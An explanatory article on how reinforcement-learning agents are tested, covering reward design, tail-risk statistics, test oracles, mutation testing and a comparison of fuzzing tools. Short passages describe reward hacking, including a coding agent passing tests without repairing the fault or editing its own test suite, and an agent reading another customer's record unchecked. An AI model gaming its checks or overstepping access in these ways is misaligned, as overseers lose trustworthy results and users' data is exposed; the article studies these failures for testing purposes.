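# Testing reinforcement-learning agents: simulated scenarios, reward checks and behaviour under changed conditions

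## What does it mean to test a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method for walking robots, self-driving cars and game players, and more recently for language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Developers don't specify what the finished agent should do in each situation, so they have to test it to find out what it does. Research on how to test these agents is fairly new. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 49 studies from 2013 to May 2025, 57% of which date from 2023 and 2024.

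In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested an agent that parks a car in a simulated car park with 20 slots, some of them occupied.

### The loop and its parts

At each step, the parking agent receives a description of the situation, such as the car's position, heading and speed, and outputs a throttle value and a steering value. The simulator calculates where the car will be a moment later and returns a new description and a reward. In Biagiola and Tonella's version, the reward at every step is a negative number proportional to the car's distance from the target slot. The agent also gets a fixed bonus for reaching the slot and a large fixed penalty for hitting a parked car.

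The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations that can occur in the car park
- a set of actions, here the possible throttle and steering values
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step
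- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, say that the designer must describe the state so that this holds. The car's position alone is not enough, because a moving car and a stationary one in the same spot will soon be in different places. They also count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, since the agent cannot change them at will. Wear on the parking car's brakes therefore changes the environment but not the agent.

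An agent may also receive less than the full state. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) distinguish the state from the observation, which can leave out hidden features of a physical system. For example, the slipperiness of the ground is part of the car park's state, but a car with only position and distance sensors cannot measure it directly.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. For the parking car, an episode ends when the car is in the right slot with the right heading, hits another car, or runs out of time. The scenario is fixed before the episode starts by a list of values called the configuration, which gives the target slot, the occupied slots, and the car's initial position and heading.

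The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Counted from step t to the final step T, it is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 counts as about 82 if it arrives after 20 steps and about 74 after 30, so discounting favours quick parking. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Training and testing can use different returns. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied agents trained with discounted values and judged the finished policies on undiscounted totals.

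The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the starting configuration, the environment's response and, in some agents, the choice of action.

### Three things that can be wrong

Suppose the trained car parks well from almost every starting pose, but hits a parked car from one rare pose, close to the row and at an awkward angle. The reward function correctly penalises the collision, so the fault is in the policy, perhaps because training included few such starts.

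Now suppose the developer's program gives the full bonus, and ends the episode, as soon as half of the car is inside the slot. Nothing the car does after that affects its return, so training gives it no practice in finishing the manoeuvre. It stops with its tail in the lane and earns the maximum. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) add in *Beyond Value* that an agent can gain reward by exploiting details of the simulator, although the same behaviour would earn it nothing outside the simulator.

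In the last case, the policy and the reward are both sound for the dry ground used in training. A wet surface changes the transition probabilities, so the car travels further under the same braking and skids into its neighbour. Gross and colleagues give a similar example of a simulated spaceship that lands safely until the slope of the ground or the strength of gravity changes slightly. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift, and it can involve changes other than those in the physics.

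Tests of a reinforcement-learning agent examine the policy, the reward, and whether behaviour carries over to other conditions. Distinguishing these matters because different faults need different repairs. A car that collides when it starts from an awkward pose may improve with more practice from that pose, but if a faulty bonus rewards it for stopping halfway, more training with that bonus will reinforce the mistake.

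A tester cannot tell from a single crash what caused it. If a car hits something on wet ground from an odd angle, the tester can rerun the same pose on dry ground, and if the car crashes there too, the water is not the whole explanation. A fault in the reward can also look like a fault in the policy to someone watching the agent. Gross and colleagues describe a spaceship that hits the surface at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast. If the violent landings earn higher returns than the gentle ones, the developer should check the reward before blaming the training.

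### Why average return hides failures

The usual way to evaluate an agent is to run many episodes and report the mean return. Take 1,000 parking episodes, of which 990 succeed with a return of 100 and 10 end in a crash with a return of 0. The mean is

(990 × 100 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 99.

A slower policy that parks safely every time with a return of 99 has the same mean return as the policy that damaged ten cars. An even slower policy that also never crashes, with a return of 98, ranks below the one that damaged the cars. A heavier crash penalty only partly helps. If each crash gave −1,000, the mean would drop to 89, but a reader who saw only that mean could not tell ten crashes from a thousand slow but harmless manoeuvres.

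Tetteh and Fleming looked at the same problem in methods designed for safety, which try to keep an agent's average "cost" (a count of violations) below a budget. In their example, the budget is 25 per episode. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10, which is within budget, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They therefore also report the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes, known as conditional value at risk, which is 100 here.

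They then measured five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards. In all nine pairings of algorithm and task that they report, the worst tenth of episodes had a cost at least 4.4 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean alone would have shown the problem. The exception was an algorithm called CPO, which on one task had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but a worst-tenth cost of 139. Its return was only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

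Even the average of the worst tenth of episodes can hide rare failures. In the parking example, the worst tenth consists of the 10 crashes and 90 perfect runs, so it still averages 90. Counting the bad episodes as well is safer. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) reports the share of episodes with at least one violation, along with the mean, the standard deviation and the worst-tenth average.

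None of these statistics helps if the sample contains no failing episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 random episodes would miss that failure about 99 times in 100.

### Why ordinary software testing does not transfer directly

A tester of ordinary software calls a function with a chosen input and compares the output with what the specification requires. If the two differ, someone can look for the faulty line. Parts of a reinforcement-learning system can be tested the same way. A simple test will catch a wrong sign in the code that computes a distance penalty, for example, but the policy is harder to test.

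No line of code specifies the intended action. The network holds many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "brake before the kerb". The reward does not specify the intended action either. As Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, it scores an action without labelling it right or wrong. Many different steering angles can lead to a clean finish. The reward can also fail to distinguish a near miss from an easy success, as in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, where every successful test earns the same reward. Testers need a separate rule, the test oracle, to decide whether an episode passed.

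The agent's actions also determine its later inputs. If it turns the wheel slightly late, it has to make its next decision with the car in a worse position. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because errors accumulate over a long episode. Checking the network's outputs one input at a time is therefore not enough. Lin and colleagues define a test case as the starting configuration of the environment, and they change nothing after the agent's first action.

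If the simulator varies the grip of the tyres at random, a car may finish cleanly in one run and crash in the next from the same starting pose. Sunba and colleagues list this randomness among the main challenges of the field because it makes fault detection inconsistent. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls it by defining a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes all the simulator's pseudo-random numbers, and by having the policy always take its most likely action. A developer can then replay a crash exactly, which greatly helps in finding its cause. However, a pass covers only one of very many possible sequences of random events, so estimating how often the car crashes still requires repeated runs with different keys.

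### One trained policy, or the algorithm behind it

"Does this agent work?" can be a question about one trained policy or about the algorithm that produced it. A developer about to put the parking car on the road wants to know how one particular set of network weights behaves. A researcher comparing two training algorithms wants to know what kind of policy each tends to produce. Because training is partly random, running the same algorithm twice yields two different policies, so the researcher has to train several with each algorithm.

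Agents can differ greatly in how often they fail. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in a driving simulator and measured the average number of random episodes needed to find a collision. The average ranged from 200 for the worst agent to 2,700 for the best, with a median of 1,000. Testing only the best agent would have given a poor idea of the others.

More test episodes cannot make up for a lack of training runs. Tetteh and Fleming ran each final policy for 100 episodes, computed its statistics, and then averaged these over the one to four training runs behind each result. Testing three policies for 100 episodes each gives a fair picture of those policies, but only three examples of what the algorithm does. The average also doesn't show whether every policy stayed within the budget. CPO's mean cost of 19 combines three policies, and any one of them may have exceeded it.

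Even results from earlier in the same training run are not a safe guide to how the final agent will behave. The log for one version of the parking task held 5,099 episodes, of which 132, or 2.6%, were failures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran 4,547 of these configurations with the final agent, and the failure rate fell to 1.4%. The result changed from failure to pass in 71 cases and from pass to failure in 20. Some of these changes may be due to the random exploratory actions that many algorithms add during training, but a developer who relied on the old log would still have wrongly expected the final agent to pass from those 20 starting positions.

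### Language-model agents in the same loop

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks, such as repairing software, fits the same description. The model is the policy. It observes the text so far, which consists of the request, its own earlier output and the results of the tools it has used. An action is the next piece of text the model writes, counted either as a single word fragment or as a whole command. The environment runs the command and adds the result to the text. The episode ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. The reward often comes only at the end, from an automatic grader called a verifier, such as a suite of software tests.

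The model can fail in much the same ways as the parking car. It may delete the wrong folder after an unusually worded request, or earn its reward with code that passes the tests without repairing the fault. It may also work well until an update changes the format of a tool's results. But the outcome is often harder to judge than in a car park. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which deals with language-model agents in general, notes that the same query can produce different and equally acceptable responses, so a tester cannot simply compare the response with an expected one.

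Agents also differ in whether they can alter how their reward is computed. Sutton and Barto place this computation outside the agent, which must not be able to change it at will. Unlike a car with only a throttle and a steering wheel, a coding agent with permission to edit the files of its own test suite can change it, so its developers have to check those permissions as well as its behaviour.

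## How is a test scenario built, and how is the result judged?

A test scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "the car in front brakes hard on a wet road". A simulator can't run that sentence, so the tester has to replace its loose words with ranges of values, perhaps a gap of 10 to 40 metres, a speed of 30 to 60 km/h, braking of 3 to 8 m/s² and a range for the road's grip. Picking one value from each range gives a configuration that the simulator can run. Engineers who test automated vehicles call these three stages the functional, logical and concrete scenarios.

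The ranges limit what the tests can find. Sampling from the ranges above will never produce a pedestrian or a speed of 80 km/h, however many episodes the tester runs.

### How large a configuration can get

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic methods of finding failures in three environments that researchers often use. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot on rough ground, and CARLA simulates city traffic. The table gives the set-up for each.

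| Environment | Values in the configuration | Values varied | The episode counts as a crash if |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2: the car's starting position and velocity | 1 | the car has not reached the top within 200 steps |
| BipedalWalker | 15, including a description of the terrain | 15 | the robot falls within 300 steps |
| CARLA | 66, including the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles | 63 | the car collides or has not arrived within 200 steps |

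Testing every combination of ten settings per value would take 100 runs for MountainCar, 10¹⁵ for BipedalWalker and 10⁶⁶ for CARLA. In the larger environments, testers can therefore only sample the combinations, and many of the samples would make no sense. For example, if a program draws the positions of 20 vehicles independently, some will overlap and others will be on the pavement.

Scenic, a scenario language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets a tester write a short program that describes a family of scenes. The program can, for example, place a parked car near the kerb at a random angle and require that it be visible from the agent's car. Scenic then generates random scenes and rejects those that break a requirement. OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry body ASAM, mainly describes what happens after the simulation starts. A tester can specify that another vehicle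 changes lane when the agent's car comes within 20 metres, and can run the same file in any simulator that supports the standard. With both languages, the tester still has to decide which situations to describe.

### Changing an environment without rewriting it

Many ready-made environments don't let a tester set the starting situation without editing their code. Gross and colleagues built Gimitest to avoid this by wrapping extra code around two functions that nearly all such environments share: "reset", which begins an episode, and "step", which carries out one action. When the test program calls reset, the environment sets up its usual start, and then the tester's code changes any values the test requires before the agent receives its first observation. The code around step can also change values at every moment of the episode, for example by adding an error to the altitude reported to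 the agent. It can also log each action and check a condition after it.

Gross and colleagues used this method on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on flat ground. They fixed the landscape and set only the initial horizontal and vertical forces on the craft, each between −1,000 and 1,000, so each configuration consisted of two numbers. The method requires access to the environment's internal values from within the same program. They had not studied environments that run on a separate simulator, such as CARLA, and Gimitest could not yet run tests in parallel.

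### Scenarios for language-model agents

For a language-model agent the configuration is mostly text and data. τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations that Barres and colleagues published in 2025, is a good example. In its telecoms tasks, a customer reports a fault such as a phone without mobile data. The scenario consists of

- a starting state, with the customer's account and a phone on which the benchmark has set one or more faults
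- the company's written policy and the tools with which the agent can look up and change the account
- a simulated user, which is a second language model with instructions about who it is, what it wants and what it knows
- a check on the final state, such as whether mobile data now works.

The simulated user also has tools, such as checking the phone's status bar or switching off flight mode. The agent cannot use these tools, so it has to explain to the user what to do. This makes the scenario more realistic but harder to repeat, because the user may word its answers differently each time. The user may also ignore its instructions, which can cause the agent to fail a task even when the agent made no mistake.

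A final-state check accepts any route to the right result, so the agent doesn't have to match a reference conversation. But it will also pass an agent that reads another customer's record along the way, if reading doesn't change the final state. A later section covers the accuracy of automatic graders of this kind.

### Crash rules and return thresholds

The three crash rules in the last column of the table above measure rather different things. A BipedalWalker robot that stood still for 300 steps would pass, since only a fall counts as a crash. In MountainCar, every "crash" is a car that ran out of time. In CARLA, a car that waits too long behind an obstacle fails just like one that hits it, while a car that misses a cyclist by a few centimetres and arrives on time passes. Crash rules are easy to apply and understand, but the number of crashes alone doesn't show which of these events took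 place.

Some tasks have no obvious failure event, so testers set a minimum return instead. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, did this for Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step until it gets there. An episode may last 500 steps, but they counted a return below −100 as a failure, so an agent that reaches the target after 120 steps still fails the test. Their search found about 1,184 failures in Acrobot, compared with 77 to 252 in each of four other environments. At least part of that gap may come from the threshold they chose.

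A return threshold also inherits any fault in the reward. The car from the previous section that earns its full bonus for stopping half inside the slot would pass any threshold a tester could set.

### Comparing two runs of the same agent

Often the tester cannot say what the right result is but can say how two results should compare. If a policy balances a pole that starts at a steep angle, it should also balance one that starts closer to upright. Rules of this kind are called metamorphic relations. In the notation of Gross and colleagues, where P(x) is the run of the policy from configuration x, a relation has the form

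$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

Here r_i relates the two configurations ("y is easier than x") and r_o relates the two results ("y does not turn out worse than x"). A pair that satisfies r_i but violates r_o reveals a fault, so testers don't need to know the ideal way to balance the pole.

They applied the rule to Cart Pole. For each start from which the policy succeeded, they reduced the pole's angle to make the start easier and ran the policy again. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy failed from the easier start after succeeding from the harder one.

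The test works only if the changed scenario really is easier. Suppose the pole leans to the right and is swinging to the left. The lean slows the swing, so an upright start with the same swing can be harder to control, and a failure there would be weak evidence of a fault in the agent. The tester has to find a change that makes the task easier whatever the other values are, such as removing an obstacle that doesn't help the agent. If the environment is random, both runs should also use the same random numbers, because otherwise bad luck in one run can look like a violation of the expected relation between them.

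A policy that fails both versions still satisfies the relation. Gross and colleagues say more generally that these relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a tester would normally use them alongside a crash rule.

### Inspecting the agent's predictions

Some agents choose an action by predicting what would follow each option. A tester can check those predictions directly, even in episodes that end well. Lam and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. The tester writes rules that every correct prediction must satisfy. A predicted state must contain only troops that some building could have produced. A base must not regain health from one state to the next. Swapping the two lanes in the input should also swap them in the prediction, which is a metamorphic relation.

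The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against various opponents. Its developers checked all 103,520 transitions it had predicted in one game that it lost. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the opponent's top base gained health, which the game does not allow. The win rate could not have revealed these errors. A false prediction does not always lead to a bad move, though, because the agent may have chosen the same action anyway.

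The rules can also be wrong. Seven graduate students who were new to the game wrote 126 rules after a short tutorial, and 16 of these were based on a misunderstanding of the game. The method also needs an agent that plans over states a person can read. This excludes planners such as MuZero, which searches over its own internal encoding, as well as the parking car's policy and any other that goes straight from observation to action.

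### Comparing the agent with a challenger

Another way to judge a run is differential testing, which runs a different policy on the same configuration. If that policy earns a higher return, the agent under test could have done better. The main difficulty is finding a second policy good enough to be worth comparing, since training one from scratch may take as much computation as training the agent did.

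Delta, a tool by He and colleagues, gets the second policy from the tests themselves, which is why they call the method self-referential.

1. It runs an ordinary search for crashes for two hours and records every step of every episode, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. It trains a new policy, the challenger, on this record alone. The training needs no further access to the environment, and in all five environments it took much less time than training the original agent.
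3. It picks a starting configuration, alters it slightly, and runs both policies from the result.
4. It reports an "optimality issue" if the challenger's return is higher than the agent's by more than a margin δ:

$$R(\tau_{\text{challenger}}) > R(\tau_{\text{agent}}) + \delta$$

5. It keeps the new configuration for further alteration if the agent reached unfamiliar states, if the challenger won, or if the two policies took unusually different paths. Then it returns to step 3 until another two hours have passed.

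A challenger policy can learn to beat the agent from the agent's own record because the record contains successes as well as failures, and training can join the good part of one episode to the good part of another. The challenger can expose issues even if it isn't better overall. In Acrobot, its average return was slightly lower than the agent's (−84.2 against −81.3), but it still exposed about 5,450 issues because it did better from those particular starts.

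Across the five environments, Delta reported an average of 2,518 issues, but He and colleagues set δ to 0, so any advantage counted, however small. In MountainCar, the agent loses one point per step, so a challenger that arrived one step earlier was enough for an issue. The researchers had divided the starting conditions into small cells, and the 3,752 issues in MountainCar fell into only 58 of them. When they grouped the agent's behaviour in those episodes, they found three or four patterns. A developer who cares about real losses would set δ to the smallest difference that matters in the application.

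Further training gives better evidence that the issues were useful. He and colleagues trained each agent further on the episodes in which the challenger had won. The average return rose in all five environments, by 12% in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot. In MountainCar, all 167 known failures disappeared. A new two-hour search then found about 37 failures in the improved agent, so rerunning only the old failures would have made the repair look complete when it wasn't.

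The basic version of Delta assumes the agent and the environment always respond the same way. For random environments, He and colleagues run each policy five times from the same start and report an issue if a statistical test finds the challenger's returns higher at the 5% level. At that level, roughly one in twenty starts where the two policies are equally good will produce a false report.

They also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the agent is close to the best possible, which seems too strong. The challenger learns only from what the agent did, so if the agent never tried a shortcut, the challenger has no example of it. Both policies are also judged by the same reward, so comparing them won't reveal an error in the reward.

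### Could the task have been done at all?

An agent can fail because the configuration made the task impossible. For example, a car that starts two metres from a wall at high speed will hit it whoever is driving. A failure is valid if the task could have been done in that scenario, and only valid failures count against the agent. Delta's optimality issues automatically meet a similar condition, because the challenger's run shows that a better result was possible, but crashes found by altering 63 values at random may have been unavoidable.

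People who write tasks for language-model agents can often show that a task is solvable by writing down a series of tool calls that completes it. Nobody can do that by hand for thousands of traffic scenes, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task in the same configuration. For each environment, they used the policy with the lowest failure rate in random tests as the second policy. That rate was 0% for MountainCar, 0% for BipedalWalker and 2.5% for CARLA, while the agents under test had failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%, respectively.

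This removes the impossible scenarios, which no policy can complete, but also every possible scenario that was too hard for both policies. Suppose both CARLA policies ran in the same 1,000 random configurations and failed at the rates above, 72 times for the agent and 25 times for the stronger policy. The check would discard between none and just over a third (25) of the agent's failures, depending on how many configurations both policies failed. That number can't be calculated from the two rates, and a search for difficult scenes may produce more shared failures than random sampling does.

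The shared failures may well be the ones a developer most needs to see. Two driving policies trained in the same simulator can have the same weakness, for instance because neither encountered a vehicle reversing out of a driveway. The check would then label the scene invalid, even though a human driver could handle it easily. Kang and colleagues describe their approach as conservative. It is reasonable for comparing search methods, because every method loses credit under the same rule. But a developer deciding whether to release a car should keep the discarded scenes and have other policies, or a person, attempt a sample of them.

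### Mutation testing: grading the tests

A test suite may find no failures because the agent is good or because the suite is poor. Mutation testing helps to distinguish these cases. The tester plants a known fault, which produces a "mutant", and checks whether the suite detects it. A suite that detects the fault is said to kill the mutant, and the share of mutants it kills is its mutation score.

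With ordinary software, one different output is enough to "kill" a mutant, meaning to detect a copy of the program with a planted fault. Reinforcement-learning agents differ even without planted faults, because training is random. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares many pairs of agents. It defines 15 types of planted fault, based on real mistakes found in developers' questions and bug reports, such as a badly chosen discount factor or too little training. Its tool can apply eight of them automatically.

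1. They train ten normal agents and ten faulty ones, in pairs that share the same random seed and so meet the same starting configurations in training.
2. They run both members of a pair on the configurations that the test suite supplies and count successes and failures.
3. They apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were really equally good. Below 5%, the suite has killed that mutant.

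If the normal agent fails 2 of 100 tests and the mutant fails 10, the probability is about 3% and the mutant counts as dead. If the mutant fails only 8, the probability is about 10% and the mutant survives. Longer suites can therefore detect subtler faults.

Sometimes the planted "fault" improves the agent. Thomas and colleagues leave such pairs out. If w of the n pairs are of this kind, the killing rate for one fault setting is

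$$K_R = \frac{\text{number of mutants killed}}{n - w}$$

The mutation score is the average of this rate over the settings of each fault, and then over the types of fault. Two kinds of mutant are removed beforehand because they would distort the score. The first behaves like the normal agent even on the training configurations, so no suite could fairly be expected to catch it. The second fails more than 90% of the training configurations that the normal agent passes, so any suite would catch it.

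They tried the method on four tasks, including Cart Pole and a parking task, and report that it separated strong test generators from weak ones much better than an earlier tool did. The score still depends on how a study defines a kill, meaning the detection of a mutant. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) compared several definitions and found that the choice can decide whether a mutant counts as killed, so scores from studies with different definitions are not comparable. Because the planted faults are mistakes in training, a high score is stronger evidence that a suite can detect a badly trained agent than that it can detect problems in a well-trained agent facing conditions absent from its training, such as rain.

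Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in systems where several language-model agents share the work. They changed the instructions, tools and permissions around the models and did not retrain the models themselves. In one example, an airline's customer service system, one agent sorts requests, another answers questions and a third changes seats. A faulty version of this system, called a mutant, might lack the link to the agent that answers questions, have a tool that returns errors, or let the question-answering agent change seats, which the original design forbids.

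They generated 1,873 mutants from ten such systems and ran their tests on 1,084 of these to limit the cost. They then built a suite in the style of common benchmarks, with tests that reach each agent and use one of its permitted tools. It detected 56% of the mutants that could visibly change which tools and links the agents used, but only 50% of the 177 mutants in which an agent could make a forbidden tool call. The customer who asks about baggage still gets an answer, and nothing in that request would prompt the agent to change a seat. To find out whether the prohibition works, a tester has to request a seat change from an agent that isn't allowed to make one and see what it does.

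Kahani and Bagherzadeh's full suite contains such a request for every forbidden pairing of agent and tool, and it detected every mutant. Their method guaranteed this result, because they counted a mutant as detectable only if one of the full suite's relevant tests could detect it. They also built the weaker suites themselves as simple stand-ins, so the 50% does not measure any company's real tests.

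Chance also affects their results. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as detected if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. A fault-free agent that departs from its usual behaviour in 30% of runs would meet that condition about 22% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes stricter criteria for language-model agents. One requires the difference to be both statistically significant and larger than a set minimum. Meeting these criteria takes more runs per test, and each run costs money.

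## How are the starting conditions that make an agent fail found?

Running random configurations to find a failure takes longer the more reliable the agent is. Lin and colleagues ran 100,000 random tests on each of four agents. The most reliable agent, which drives a weak car out of a valley in Mountain Car, failed only 56 of its tests. At that rate, a developer whose simulator needs 20 seconds per episode would wait about ten hours, on average, for the first failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose configurations more likely to cause one.

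### Testing near the places where a search got stuck

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps to the right past pits and enemies. They first solved the level with a search program that does no learning.

1. A depth-first search tries an action and continues from the resulting state. When the character dies, or no untried action is left, it goes back to an earlier state and tries something else. It stops at the end of the level.
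2. The successful route passes through some states where the search took a wrong turn and had to come back. Tappler and colleagues call these boundary states, because one wrong action there can make death unavoidable.
3. The tester replays the route's actions up to a boundary state and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The agent fails the test if the character dies in that time.

In effect, the state in which the agent takes over is its starting configuration.

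If the game responds at random, trying an action once doesn't show everything it can lead to. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, the search has to repeat the action n times, where

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For an outcome with a 10% chance, 90% confidence takes 22 repetitions.

An agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10% of the tests at boundary states, while the agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38%. Tappler and colleagues also handed control to the agent a few steps before or after each boundary state, which exposed failures where the agent had passed the original test. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents took several days on a cluster.

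A failure at one of these states is valid because the rest of the route leads safely to the end of the level. But the tests cover the surroundings of only one route. The search also took little computation because two kinds of move were enough to finish most levels, whereas a car with continuous steering has no short list of actions to try at each step.

Tappler and colleagues also used the route to test the agent in situations it might not know. Over 50 generations, a program randomly altered the route's sequence of actions and kept versions that earned high rewards or reached new parts of the level. Replaying part of one of these sequences puts the agent in such a situation, and the reward it then earns can be compared with the reward from the rest of the sequence. Fuzzing also works by altering an input, running it and keeping the useful results.

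### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer for reinforcement-learning agents usually starts with a collection of configurations, called seeds, which the tester has often drawn at random.

1. It picks a seed, preferring those that seem promising.
2. It alters the seed slightly, for example by moving another vehicle half a metre.
3. It runs the agent from the new configuration and records the states, the rewards and the outcome.
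4. It saves the configuration as a failure if the agent crashed. If the agent survived but the episode looks promising, it adds the configuration to the seeds. Then it returns to step 1.

The methods differ mainly in which starting conditions they treat as promising. MDPFuzz uses rewards to decide how often to pick each seed, favouring those whose return changes sharply after a small alteration. The original version also measured how unusual an episode's states were, using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes earlier data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. This calculation can be very slow. In a task with a simulated humanoid, Lin and colleagues needed about 553 seconds to analyse a single test, so they switched that part off.

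CureFuzz measures unfamiliarity more cheaply. As He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, explain, it uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The target network T has random weights that never change. During the search, the fuzzer trains the predictor network P to reproduce T's output for every state the agent visits. The novelty of a state s is the remaining error:

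$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

T's output serves only as a target for P to learn. P has been trained on states like those in earlier tests, so its error is small on such states and usually larger on unfamiliar ones. CureFuzz averages the error over all states in an episode and combines this average with estimates of how likely the seed is to lead to new situations and to crashes.

SeqDivFuzz tries to save time by stopping an episode early if its states so far are too similar to those of earlier tests, which it checks with a neural network.

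In quality-diversity search, the tester chooses features that describe how the agent behaved, such as a robot's average speed and how far it leaned. The program divides the possible combinations of these features into cells and keeps the configuration with the worst result in each cell. It then alters these configurations to produce the next tests, so the search continues across many types of behaviour even after it has found one bad region. Its success depends partly on whether the chosen features separate failures that matter.

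STARLA needs more access to the agent because it relies on Q-values, which some agents calculate to estimate the return that would follow each available action. According to Lin and colleagues, STARLA uses these values to turn an episode into a string of zeros and ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts from the string how likely the episode is to fail, and the search favours episodes with a high predicted chance of failure. Training the forest requires episodes with known outcomes, and STARLA can't be used without modification on an agent that has no Q-values.

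### Five methods and random testing under the same conditions

Researchers have often tested a new fuzzer on different tasks from those used for earlier fuzzers, and left out random testing. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five methods: MDPFuzz (in an updated version), CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, a quality-diversity method and G-Model. They gave each method 12 hours in each environment, on the same hardware, and repeated every experiment five times. G-Model uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to learn what normal configurations look like and then generate unusual ones.

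The table gives the average number of tests and of unique valid crashes for the walking robot and the city-driving simulator.

| Method | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| Quality-diversity | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
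| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments. It found 49% more than random testing in BipedalWalker, but only 2% more in MountainCar (5,861 against 5,731). Random testing beat the other four methods in both of these environments.

Much of this is because an episode of BipedalWalker takes a fraction of a second, so a fuzzer that stops to train a network or compare sequences could have run many more tests in that time. SeqDivFuzz ran only one test for every 60 that random testing ran. Its tests also produced crashes less often, at 1.3% compared with 1.8% for random testing.

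CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in BipedalWalker in every repetition, the same as the number of seeds Kang and colleagues supplied. This suggests that it drops a seed after one crash. They report that both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours in BipedalWalker and within four in MountainCar.

An episode in CARLA takes about 18 seconds, so a fuzzer's own computation time matters less. All six methods ran roughly 2,000 tests each, and three of the five fuzzers found more crashes than random testing did. About 15% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of random tests. However, the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was about 160, or 55% of the mean. A run one standard deviation below the mean would have found about 131 crashes, fewer than the random average of 157. Kang and colleagues' single statistical ranking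 puts MDPFuzz first, but it combines all three environments, so MDPFuzz's advantage in CARLA alone is less certain.

The ranking also depends on whether the number of tests is limited. In BipedalWalker, 5.6% of the quality-diversity tests caused a crash, compared with 3.3% of MDPFuzz's, but MDPFuzz found more crashes overall because it ran almost three times as many tests. With a physical robot, where each run takes a technician several minutes, far fewer tests would be possible, and quality-diversity search might well be the better choice.

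### Using what people know about difficult tasks

Rewards can be a poor guide when an agent rarely fails. In Cart Pole, every success earns the same reward, so a fuzzer can't use rewards to identify tests that came close to failure. The problem is worse in Lunar Lander, where some safe landings in the middle of the tested range earn low rewards and draw the search away from the crashes. Mountain Car suits reward-guided methods better because starts with low rewards surround the ones that fail.

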